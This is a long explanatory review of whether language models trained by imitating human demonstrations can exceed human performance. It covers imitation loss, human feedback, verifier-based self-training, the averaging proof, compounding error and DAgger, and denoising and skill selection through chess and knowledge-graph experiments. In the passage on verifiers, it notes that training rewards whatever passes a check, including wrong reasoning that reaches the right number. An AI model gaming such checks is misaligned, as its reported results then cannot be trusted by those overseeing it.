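# Whether training on human demonstrations can take AI past the limits of human data

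## Three ways to train a model, and three meanings of a ceiling

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models in chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to write software and to do mathematics. The models acquire most of their abilities by imitation. Developers collect text that people wrote and adjust the model until it gives that text a high probability. A *demonstration* is an example of a task that a person has done, and the person is the *demonstrator*. Demonstrations can include web pages, worked exam solutions, records of chess games and the movements of someone steering a robot arm.

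One would expect a model that only imitates people to become, at best, as good as they are. Developers now also train models on people's judgements of the models' output and on data the models generate themselves. Researchers disagree about whether imitation stops at the human level and whether these additions get past it, partly because they define the limit differently.

### Predicting the next token

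A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the idea of predicting text this way to the mathematician Andrey Markov and then to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 used a look-up table to predict each character from the few before it. A modern model replaces the table with a neural network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

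Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the parameters as $\theta$. The imitation loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to what the demonstrator wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that reduce this number. Suppose the demonstrator's text runs "96 / 16 =" and the next token is "6". If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds about 4.6.

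The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful. If seven of ten demonstrators write "6" at this point and three write "8", the loss is lowest for a model that gives "6" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3, and that model makes the mistake as often as the people did.

The same loss works outside language. In robotics and planning, where the method is called behavioural cloning, the model predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation, instead of the next token from the preceding text. The demonstrator can also be software. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), a study of scheduling problems, the model imitates the solutions of a search program.

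Developers apply the imitation loss in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model trains on an enormous body of text that people wrote for other purposes. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use because it may not answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example that a freshly pretrained model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a far smaller set of questions paired with good answers. The loss is the same, but developers usually compute it only on the answers, so the model isn't trained to produce the questions.

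The Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its training recipe for one family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, code and scientific papers, and fine-tuned the reasoning models on about 2.3 million examples. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers in those examples. In 2022, by Lambert's account, the standard recipe used some ten thousand fine-tuning examples, mostly written by people. So "imitation" now often means imitating a model that was itself first trained on human text.

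### One problem, three kinds of training

A school math problem shows how the methods differ. It comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), for which people wrote 8,500 problems with worked solutions. In it, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The written solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

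Under imitation, a person writes the output and nobody judges it. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce that person's solution, token by token. If the model gives a higher probability to an equally correct step, such as "4 × 24 = 96", training doesn't reward it. Much of the benefit comes from including the steps of the solution (a *reasoning trace*). When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters on the final answers alone, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% when they included the steps.

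Human feedback and self-generated data usually enter training through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that starts out switching the heater on and off at random. It scores a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many rounds it settles on heating when the room is cold. Nobody ever showed it a good sequence of switchings. For a language model the "action" is a whole response $y$ to a question $q$, and training seeks the parameters that give the highest expected score:

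$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q, y)]$$

Reinforcement learning resembles imitation more closely than the two formulas suggest. Imitation moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid q)$, which most quickly raises the probability of the demonstrator's response $y$. Reinforcement learning uses the same direction for a response the model wrote, but multiplies it by a weight. The weight is positive if the response scored above some baseline (often the average of a group of attempts) and negative if it scored below. Unlike a demonstration, a score can therefore push the model away from a response, but only one the model has tried.

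With human feedback, the model produces the output and a person judges it. The model might write two solutions to the cookie problem, one that reaches 6 and one that doesn't convert dozens into cookies and reaches half a cookie per person. The person marks the first as better. Since nobody can read every output, developers usually train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict such judgements and supply the scores. Training pushes the language model towards outputs people prefer and away from those they reject, without prescribing particular wording. People can also judge individual steps instead of choosing between whole answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to read solutions by a DeepMind model and mark the first step that contained a serious mistake.

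With self-generated data, the model again produces the output, but the judge is a *verifier*, meaning whatever decides if an output is right. For Beth's cookies, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare the model's final number with 6. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the now common form of this training by its use of a fixed rule in place of the learned reward model. Training pushes the model towards whatever passes the check, which can include incorrect reasoning. For example, a solution that adds the first two numbers in the problem, 4 + 2 = 6, also passes. In some schemes, called *closed loops*, the model itself judges the outputs, with no answer key and no person involved.

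Uesato and colleagues compared imitation with training on self-generated data, using this same set of problems. Their 70-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of final answers wrong with only five worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the human solutions reduced the error to 22.3%. They also tried training the model on its own solutions. Over several rounds, they generated 96 solutions to each training problem, kept those that ended in the right number and trained the model on them with the ordinary imitation loss. This reduced the error to 23.5% with only the five human solutions. However, 19.8% of this model's correct answers had at least one wrong step in their reasoning, against 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions, though the raters disagreed often enough for the two ranges to overlap. Combining both kinds of training reduced the final-answer error to 20.2%. These results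 are old and the problems are easy; by late 2025, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2% on MATH, a collection that Cobbe and colleagues had described as significantly more complex than their own.

The self-generating arm still depended on people for the problems and the answer key. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) rank training methods on a five-step ladder by what people must keep supplying. Answer keys are on the lowest step because someone has to provide an answer for every new problem, even if a program checks the model's output against it. The second step uses judges, such as reward models, that apply human standards to new outputs. The third uses scores that no longer rest mainly on human judgement. The fourth adds tasks and practice environments that develop during training without continued human design, and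 the fifth is a loop in which the tasks, the scores and the model all develop together. "The model trains on its own data" can describe almost any of these steps, so it is worth asking where the problems and scores came from.

In practice, developers use these methods in sequence. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned first, then trained on 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse response, then ran reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. They added the pairs because further fine-tuning on reasoning traces from another model, Qwen 3 32B, made their model worse, which they took as a sign of "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". When they paired Qwen's responses with those of a much weaker model and trained their own model to prefer Qwen's, it improved. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% after fine-tuning,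 70.7% after training on the pairs, and 72.5% after reinforcement learning, which a longer run raised to 78.1%. This is thin evidence about imitation in general because it comes from one pair of models of similar strength, but it does show that responses can be useful in comparisons even when they are useless as demonstrations.

### Three ceilings

People who speak of a ceiling on imitation may have any of three limits in mind.

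The *quality ceiling* is the supposed limit that a model can be no better than its best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, make this exact. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the demonstrators, $\hat{f}$ the model that imitates them, and $R$ the average score on the task. The model passes the ceiling if

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

They also prove that a perfect imitator never outperforms the best demonstrator, at least when every demonstrator contributes equally. Such a model makes each choice as often as the group did, so its score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best score. The proof does not establish whether real models are perfect imitators in this sense.

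The *knowledge ceiling* is the supposed limit that a model cannot discover anything that no human already knows. It compares the model with all humans, including those whose work was never in the training data.

The *supply ceiling* is a limit on quantity, since usable human-made data is finite and expert work is expensive to commission. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, distinguish this scarcity from what they call human cognitive bounds. That phrase covers both quality and knowledge, which also need to be separated.

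A chess experiment shows why. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the moves of amateur games from Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, so they passed the quality ceiling by outplaying everyone they had learned from. They were still far below the knowledge ceiling, because many Lichess players are rated above 1900 and already knew whatever the models had worked out.

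A model can pass the supply ceiling without passing the quality ceiling. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, about 7,100 training problems yielded some 680,000 attempted solutions per round, far more than anyone would pay people to write. The model still failed on nearly a quarter of the test problems, though Cobbe and colleagues estimate that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. A program could also pass only the knowledge ceiling. It might be poor at mathematics by any general measure, but try millions of constructions against a reliable checker and find one that nobody had seen.

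Researchers hold four views on which of these limits are real. The first is that imitation stops at the human level. The second is that an imitator can outdo the people it copies, given the right mixture of them. The third is that human judgement can take a model further than human examples can. The fourth is that training on self-generated data with an outside check has no human ceiling. The disagreements are mainly about five questions. Does reinforcement learning add abilities, or does it only bring out what pretraining put there? What do the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 show? Can a model keep improving by judging its own work? How much human data does it still need? Do the gains extend to work that no program can check?

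## The view that imitation stops at the human level

The best-known case for this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but they think it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important tasks. They argue that further progress has to come from *experience*, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

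### What human data doesn't contain

Part of their argument is that only data better than what a model can already produce will improve it, and that developers have used most of that data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. The shortage gets worse as models improve, because more of the existing text falls below the models' level.

Silver and Sutton also point out that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in existing human data. This is true, but it doesn't show that a model trained on that data can't produce them. A new proof is often a new arrangement of familiar steps. A model that has learned the steps might arrange them in a way nobody has tried, and Silver and Sutton don't explain why it couldn't.

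Their best argument is a thought experiment. An agent that learned to reason from human thoughts and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one trained 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People moved from each explanation to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that can't do this, they write, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The example is strong because the errors in it are shared, and adding more demonstrators doesn't help if they all believe the same wrong thing.

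Still, people write down observations as well as beliefs. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from tables of positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded, at a time when astronomers built their theories out of circles. A model trained to predict Brahe's tables would reduce its loss by finding the ellipses. So human data can contain evidence against what the people who recorded it believed, but not the results of experiments nobody has run, and the thought experiment still applies to those cases.

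Sutton has since raised a more basic objection. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, because the model gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton disagreed. He said that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a model that only imitates has no truth to guess at. He argued that it has a record of what a person said in a given situation, but nothing that makes one reply right and another wrong. In his view, such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

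The distinction is less clear than Sutton makes it, since predicting what Brahe would write down is close to predicting where Mars will be. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that mathematics is different, because there a system can have the goal of finding the proof. So he objects only to imitation without a goal, and that objection is compatible with Patel's suggestion. His remaining reason for not starting from imitation is that, historically, researchers who started from human knowledge became attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computation. He described his explanation of why this happens as speculation.

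The disagreement had narrowed further by 2026. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia's interview with them, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Silver has taken a stricter position with his own company, and its investors Huang and Lin describe it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as building a learner with no pretraining.

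Sutton and Javed rejected a popular way around the limited supply of human data, which is to have programs generate more. Sutton called it "a big mistake". Javed objected that human experts must still decide which generated data is good. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does, engineers would first have to work out what the right data looks like, but they wouldn't have to if the drone learned from its own flights. This argument applies to data that people design, not to training in which the model makes attempts and the environment scores them.

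### The averaging argument

The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a perfect imitator can't beat its best demonstrator takes only a few lines. Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators. For each input $x$ (a question, or a chess position) one of them, picked at random with equal chances, supplies the output. If $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ answers $y$, the training data follow the average

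$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A model $f$ that minimises the imitation loss on unlimited data reproduces this average exactly. The expected loss on an input splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{f}, f) = H(\bar{f}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{f} \,\|\, f)$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the demonstrators, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from theirs. It is never negative and is zero only when $f = \bar{f}$.

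Now give each answer a reward $r(x, y)$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward $R$ weights each answer's reward by its probability, so it is linear in those probabilities, and the reward of an average is the average of the rewards:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \bar{f}(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three students answer 90%, 60% and 60% of questions correctly, a perfect imitator of the group gets their average, 70%, which is better than two of them but worse than the best. It matches the best student only if all three are equally good.

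The same formula implies a version of the knowledge ceiling. An answer has a probability above zero in the average only if at least one demonstrator might give it, so a perfect imitator never answers a question in a way that none of its demonstrators ever would.

The proof is sound, but whether it applies to real training depends on its assumptions. One is that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose one teacher correctly answers every algebra question and half the geometry questions, another does the reverse, and a test is half algebra and half geometry. Each teacher scores 75%. A model that imitates them also scores 75% if the training questions are divided between them at random, but 100% if each teacher answers only questions in their stronger subject. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail if demonstrators are not weighted equally.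 People on the web write more about what they know, which suggests that the assumption fails in a way that helps the model, though it is hard to say how much.

The proof also assumes that the model draws its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned. But developers can sample at a low "temperature", which favours the most likely answers. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues outplayed their demonstrators this way. Finally, the perfect imitator is trained on unlimited data and can represent any function. A real model has to generalize to inputs that weren't in its training data, and its answers there may be better or worse than what the demonstrators would have done.

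### Errors that compound

The averaging argument treats a task as one question with one answer. But driving a car or writing a long proof takes many steps, each starting where the last one ended. On such tasks, there is reason to expect an imitator to do worse than even its average demonstrator.

Recordings of competent drivers rarely show a car halfway onto the verge. A model that steers slightly wrong can end up there, in a situation that no demonstration covers, and its next action may be worse. Suppose the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the demonstrator gets into, and that after its first error it may go wrong at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps the expected number of errors is then at most about

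$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the clone's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\epsilon$, a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the extra cost does grow this fast on some problems, and gives a formula for one in which each prediction takes the previous output as its input. By that formula, a model that errs once in 1,000 predictions when given correct inputs will make about 4.7 errors in 100 steps when it runs on its own outputs, compared with 0.1 if the errors didn't compound.

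Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model first learns to imitate a recording of the demonstrator. It then performs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels every situation it reached with the action they would have taken there. The model retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This gives the model demonstrations of how to recover from its own errors. Ross and colleagues showed that the excess cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the model itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If a good driver can always get back on the road within a few steps, $u$ is small and the growth is linear in $T$. If a single mistake ruins the whole task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain cloning.

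DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training. Experts also struggle to give useful corrections while control keeps switching between them and the machine, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a robotics paper. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models that carry out long series of actions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning is often better at long tasks than most theorists had for years inferred from the $T^2$ bound. They looked at the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator at any point in the task, instead of counting errors step by step. Until the first departure, model and demonstrator are in the same situations, so if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, this chance is the same whichever of the two is in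 control. If the chance is 1% on a task of 1,000 steps, and the model can lose at most one point per step, it loses at most 10 points on average.

It then matters whether the chance of departing from the demonstrator's behavior grows with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to under the ordinary imitation loss. For a given number of demonstrations, the model's shortfall grows at most linearly with length, and if the total reward is fixed (one point for a finished task, say), it doesn't grow at all. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, models trained by imitation did as well on long tasks as on short ones. The pattern was similar but less clear for text generation.

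The result holds only if the same parameters are used at every step, as they are in language models, and the demonstrator is consistent. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, even if the model can consult the demonstrator during training. For noisy demonstrators, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) nevertheless gives a formal justification for training the model on its own attempts with the demonstrator's feedback.

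The most demanding condition is probably that some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the demonstrator exactly. No model of limited size can do this for everyone who writes on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds that when no setting does, training token by token can leave a model worse than the best one available by a factor that grows with the length of the text, and that no change to the token-level loss removes this growth. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but the one the paper identifies requires too much computation to be practical.

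The problem is harder for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is simple and steady, whereas with discrete tokens they grow at most polynomially. The paper also shows that cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are varied enough.

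This evidence for a human ceiling is weaker than it first appears. Compounding error explains why a clone may fall below its demonstrator, but people can supply the remedies, which are better coverage, more data or corrections. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly concludes that a failed clone is reason to look for gaps in the data before blaming imitation itself, because training on human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparisons could not. These fixes don't get a model past the demonstrator either, though. DAgger's guarantee is only that the model will come close to the demonstrator's own performance.

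### What written solutions leave out

A more specific complaint about human demonstrations of reasoning is that people usually write up a solution after finding it and leave out how they found it.

A textbook might factor 5,959 in one line: 5,959 = 80² − 21² = (80 − 21)(80 + 21) = 59 × 101. Anyone can check it, but the line doesn't show where the 80 came from. The writer may have started from the first square above 5,959 and worked upwards. The first two squares, 78² and 79², are too large by 125 and 282, neither of which is a square. The next, 80², is too large by 441, which is 21². The printed solution leaves out the method, which consists of the two failed attempts and the decision to continue.

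The imitation loss trains the model to give "80" a high probability immediately after "5,959 =". To do so, the model must carry out the search internally before it writes the next token, memorise the answer, or learn that solutions of this type begin with some round-looking square. The last is the easiest to learn, and it produces text that looks like a solution. Polished solutions also rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and going back, so a model that takes a wrong step has been trained on few examples of what to do next. The missing recordings of cars on the verge leave the same gap in driving data.

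*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), drawing on earlier work, says that training on human solutions may lead to superficial imitation or memorisation, because these solutions can be concise and very unlike the reasoning a model would produce. A demonstration suits the abilities of the person who gave it. In the Sequoia interview, for example, Javed said that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out.

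Some recent measurements fit this account. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 10,000 worked solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 51.5% on MATH-500, a set of problems of mixed difficulty, but fell from 7.3% to 1.9% on the much harder 2024 AIME competition. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved on MATH-500, from 23.2% to 40.7%, but got slightly worse on both years of the AIME tested and on two other competition sets. One would expect this pattern if the solutions had taught the models how an answer should look and which steps are usual, while making them worse at finding unusual steps.

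The same experiments also suggest that much of the damage came from forcing the model to copy every token equally hard, rather than from the solutions themselves. Miao and colleagues tested an existing variant of fine-tuning that uses the same 10,000 solutions but gives less weight to tokens the model rates as unlikely. With this variant, the larger model scored 68.3% on MATH-500 and 9.0% on the AIME, so fine-tuning no longer lowered its score on the hard problems. Their own method, which also trains the model on its own correct solutions, averaged only slightly higher across six tests (32.3% against 32.1%). These are also small models of a 2024 generation that solved very few AIME problems to begin with, so the drop may not be as large in stronger models.

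Models can learn sound reasoning from human solutions to easy problems, as they did with the school word problems that Uesato and colleagues used. Solving a three-step word problem about cookies takes little search, so the written solution leaves out little of the reasoning.

The complaint therefore applies mainly to polished solutions to hard problems. People sometimes record their false starts in forum threads, drafts and software edit histories, though these records are less common than finished work. Imitation can succeed when the demonstrations include the search for a solution. The Olmo 3 reasoning model, which imitated traces from other models, could solve most AIME problems before any reinforcement learning of its own. But those other models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the search that Olmo 3 copied did not come from people.

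A model can also use human solutions as hints instead of copying them. Phan and colleagues let a model try each problem alone. If all its attempts fail, they show it the first part of the human solution, and a longer part the next time if it fails again. When a hint leads to a better answer than the model found alone, they train the model to produce that answer, in its own words, from the question alone. They report that this worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning for both text-only models and models that also take images.

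## The view that an imitator can outdo the people it copies

Some researchers argue that a language model trained only to predict what people wrote isn't limited to what those people could do. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance. He argued that one can ask a smart enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. That person doesn't have to exist, provided the model has learned enough about how people differ to extrapolate beyond the best of them.

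In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published the same year, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related point that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "5,959, 59, 101". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 5,959 to predict what comes next. A model would lower its loss on this page by learning to factor better than the writer can.

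So nothing in the loss limits a model to the human level. But that doesn't mean training will get a model past it, and Sutskever assumed a model that was smart enough. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says people are often confused about how an agent trained to mimic an expert could outperform one, and answers that such an agent generally isn't designed to. The case that an imitator can outdo the people it copies therefore depends on specific mechanisms by which it could happen anyway.

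### Errors that cancel out

The best-understood mechanism is *denoising*, the removal of scattered errors. Suppose three chess players face the same position, and each finds the best move half the time. When they miss it, the first retreats a bishop, the second pushes a pawn and the third gives a pointless check. A perfect imitator of the group gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake a probability of 1/6. An imitator that samples its moves from those probabilities plays the best move half the time, as the players do, but one that always picks the most likely move plays the best move every time.

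The sampling temperature $\tau$ lets developers choose anything between these two rules. In its usual form, it changes the model's probabilities $p$ to

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. The probability of the best move in the example rises to 75% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 96% at $\tau = 0.25$, and approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero.

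Suppose the players share a weakness in another position, where each finds the best move 45% of the time and falls for the same tempting capture the other 55%. Sampling at $\tau = 1$ scores 45%, but always playing the most likely move scores 0%, which is worse than any of the players. Low temperature works like a vote, so it removes individual mistakes but makes shared ones more frequent.

At very low temperature, a model almost always plays the group's most common move, so its score over many positions is the share in which that move is right. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if this score is higher than that demonstrator's. This doesn't conflict with their proof about perfect imitators, which assumes sampling at $\tau = 1$. They also showed that one demonstrator can be enough. If a player knows the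 best moves but sometimes plays a random one, the best move is still the most common in the record, and the model learns to play like that player without the random moves. Something similar may contribute to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels makes fewer mistakes than its teacher.

Their chess experiment tested this using real players' games. Each model had 50 million parameters and saw only the moves and result of each game as text, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but neither outperformed its demonstrators when it sampled normally. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't outperform its demonstrators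 at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, low-temperature moves gave the model trained on the weakest players a chance of winning about two percentage points higher, on average, than normally sampled moves did, but in some positions the difference was more than five points. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make different blunders. The model played more consistently at low temperature, but it still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time, up from 23% at $\tau = 1$.

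Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data weren't diverse enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player is not a 2000 player with random errors added. Voting can't supply a better player's understanding if nobody in the group has it. To check the diversity of the data, they measured the entropy of the players' moves in common positions, which is higher when players spread their choices more evenly. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000, less in those of players up to 1300, and least in those of players up to 1500. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect this pattern: most tasks have few optimal solutions but many mediocre ones, so weaker demonstrators differ more from each other.

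The chess evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin, because it comes from only three models and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is unique. A model this small, which has to work out the board from a list of moves, might also struggle to get far beyond 1500 no matter what data it was trained on. A simulation in the same paper tests the explanation more directly, because the researchers controlled how much the demonstrators differed. Five artificial labellers sorted points into ten classes, each using its own randomly distorted copy of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

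Denoising can therefore take a model past the quality ceiling, but it has no obvious way to take one past the knowledge ceiling, because the winning answer has to be one that some demonstrators already give. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Putting together what different people know

A vote gives the wrong answer when most voters share a misconception, as people often do about specialised subjects. An imitator can still do well on such questions if the people who write about a subject are mostly the ones who understand it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *skill selection* and works out what it requires for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$.

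Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that an answer to question $x$ in the training data came from $a$, and let $r_a(x)$ be the score that $a$ can expect on that question. A perfect imitator then scores $g(a \mid x)\,r_a(x) + g(b \mid x)\,r_b(x)$. It beats $a$ on average only if $b$'s answers help more than they hurt, that is, if $\mathbb{E}_x[g(b \mid x)(r_b(x) - r_a(x))] > 0$. It beats $b$ only if the same holds with the two swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives

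$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

For the imitator to beat both demonstrators, each has to answer more of the questions on which they are the better of the two. The algebra and geometry teachers are each perfect in one subject and right half the time in the other, so both score 75%. If each supplies 80% of the answers in their stronger subject, the imitator scores 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, even without a low temperature. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one teacher is at least as good as the other at everything, the imitator can't beat that teacher however they divide the questions.

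Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas in an invented world. They took the structure of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about this world, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs. Since the facts were invented, GPT-2 couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

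They began with denoising. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it stayed close to the experts' level. The most likely answer is usually right because the 20 or so experts who know a typical fact all give the same answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

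For selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made each expert better at some areas than others. An expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. However, even in the loosest setting, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they had fully mastered as one from an area they knew nothing about, and people on the web may be less selective than that.

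On some subjects the pattern is probably reversed. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Cunningham (2023) points out that the people who write most about conspiracy theories, partisan politics or pseudoscience may be the least accurate. A model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as facts.

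Selection also requires a demonstrator who knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues next tested questions that no single demonstrator could answer. Suppose one expert has written that Ana Brel was born in Tarsk, and another that the mayor of Tarsk is Ivo Lenn. Neither expert can name the mayor of Brel's birthplace, but a model trained on both has seen the two facts needed to answer. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the format, they added up to 80,000 two-step questions in which both facts came from the same expert.

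The model learned nearly all the single facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined facts from two experts. A baseline of simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Stating the single facts in more varied wording raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step (here, the birthplace) raised its score to over 60%.

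The averaging argument doesn't cover these results, because it applies only to questions of the kind the demonstrators answered. The model sometimes answered new kinds of questions by combining facts. It was much better at this when it could write the steps down, because that splits a question nobody could answer into two answerable ones. The model then passes the knowledge ceiling in a literal sense, since no expert in this world knew who governs Brel's birthplace, but anyone who read both paragraphs could have worked it out. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover what they call "skill discovery".

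### How superhuman is superhuman?

Cunningham's essay, written two years before the knowledge-graph experiments, lists five ways in which an imitator could beat people. The first three, which he calls noise, specialisation and interpolation, correspond to denoising, selection and combining facts. The other two are better priors and tacit knowledge.

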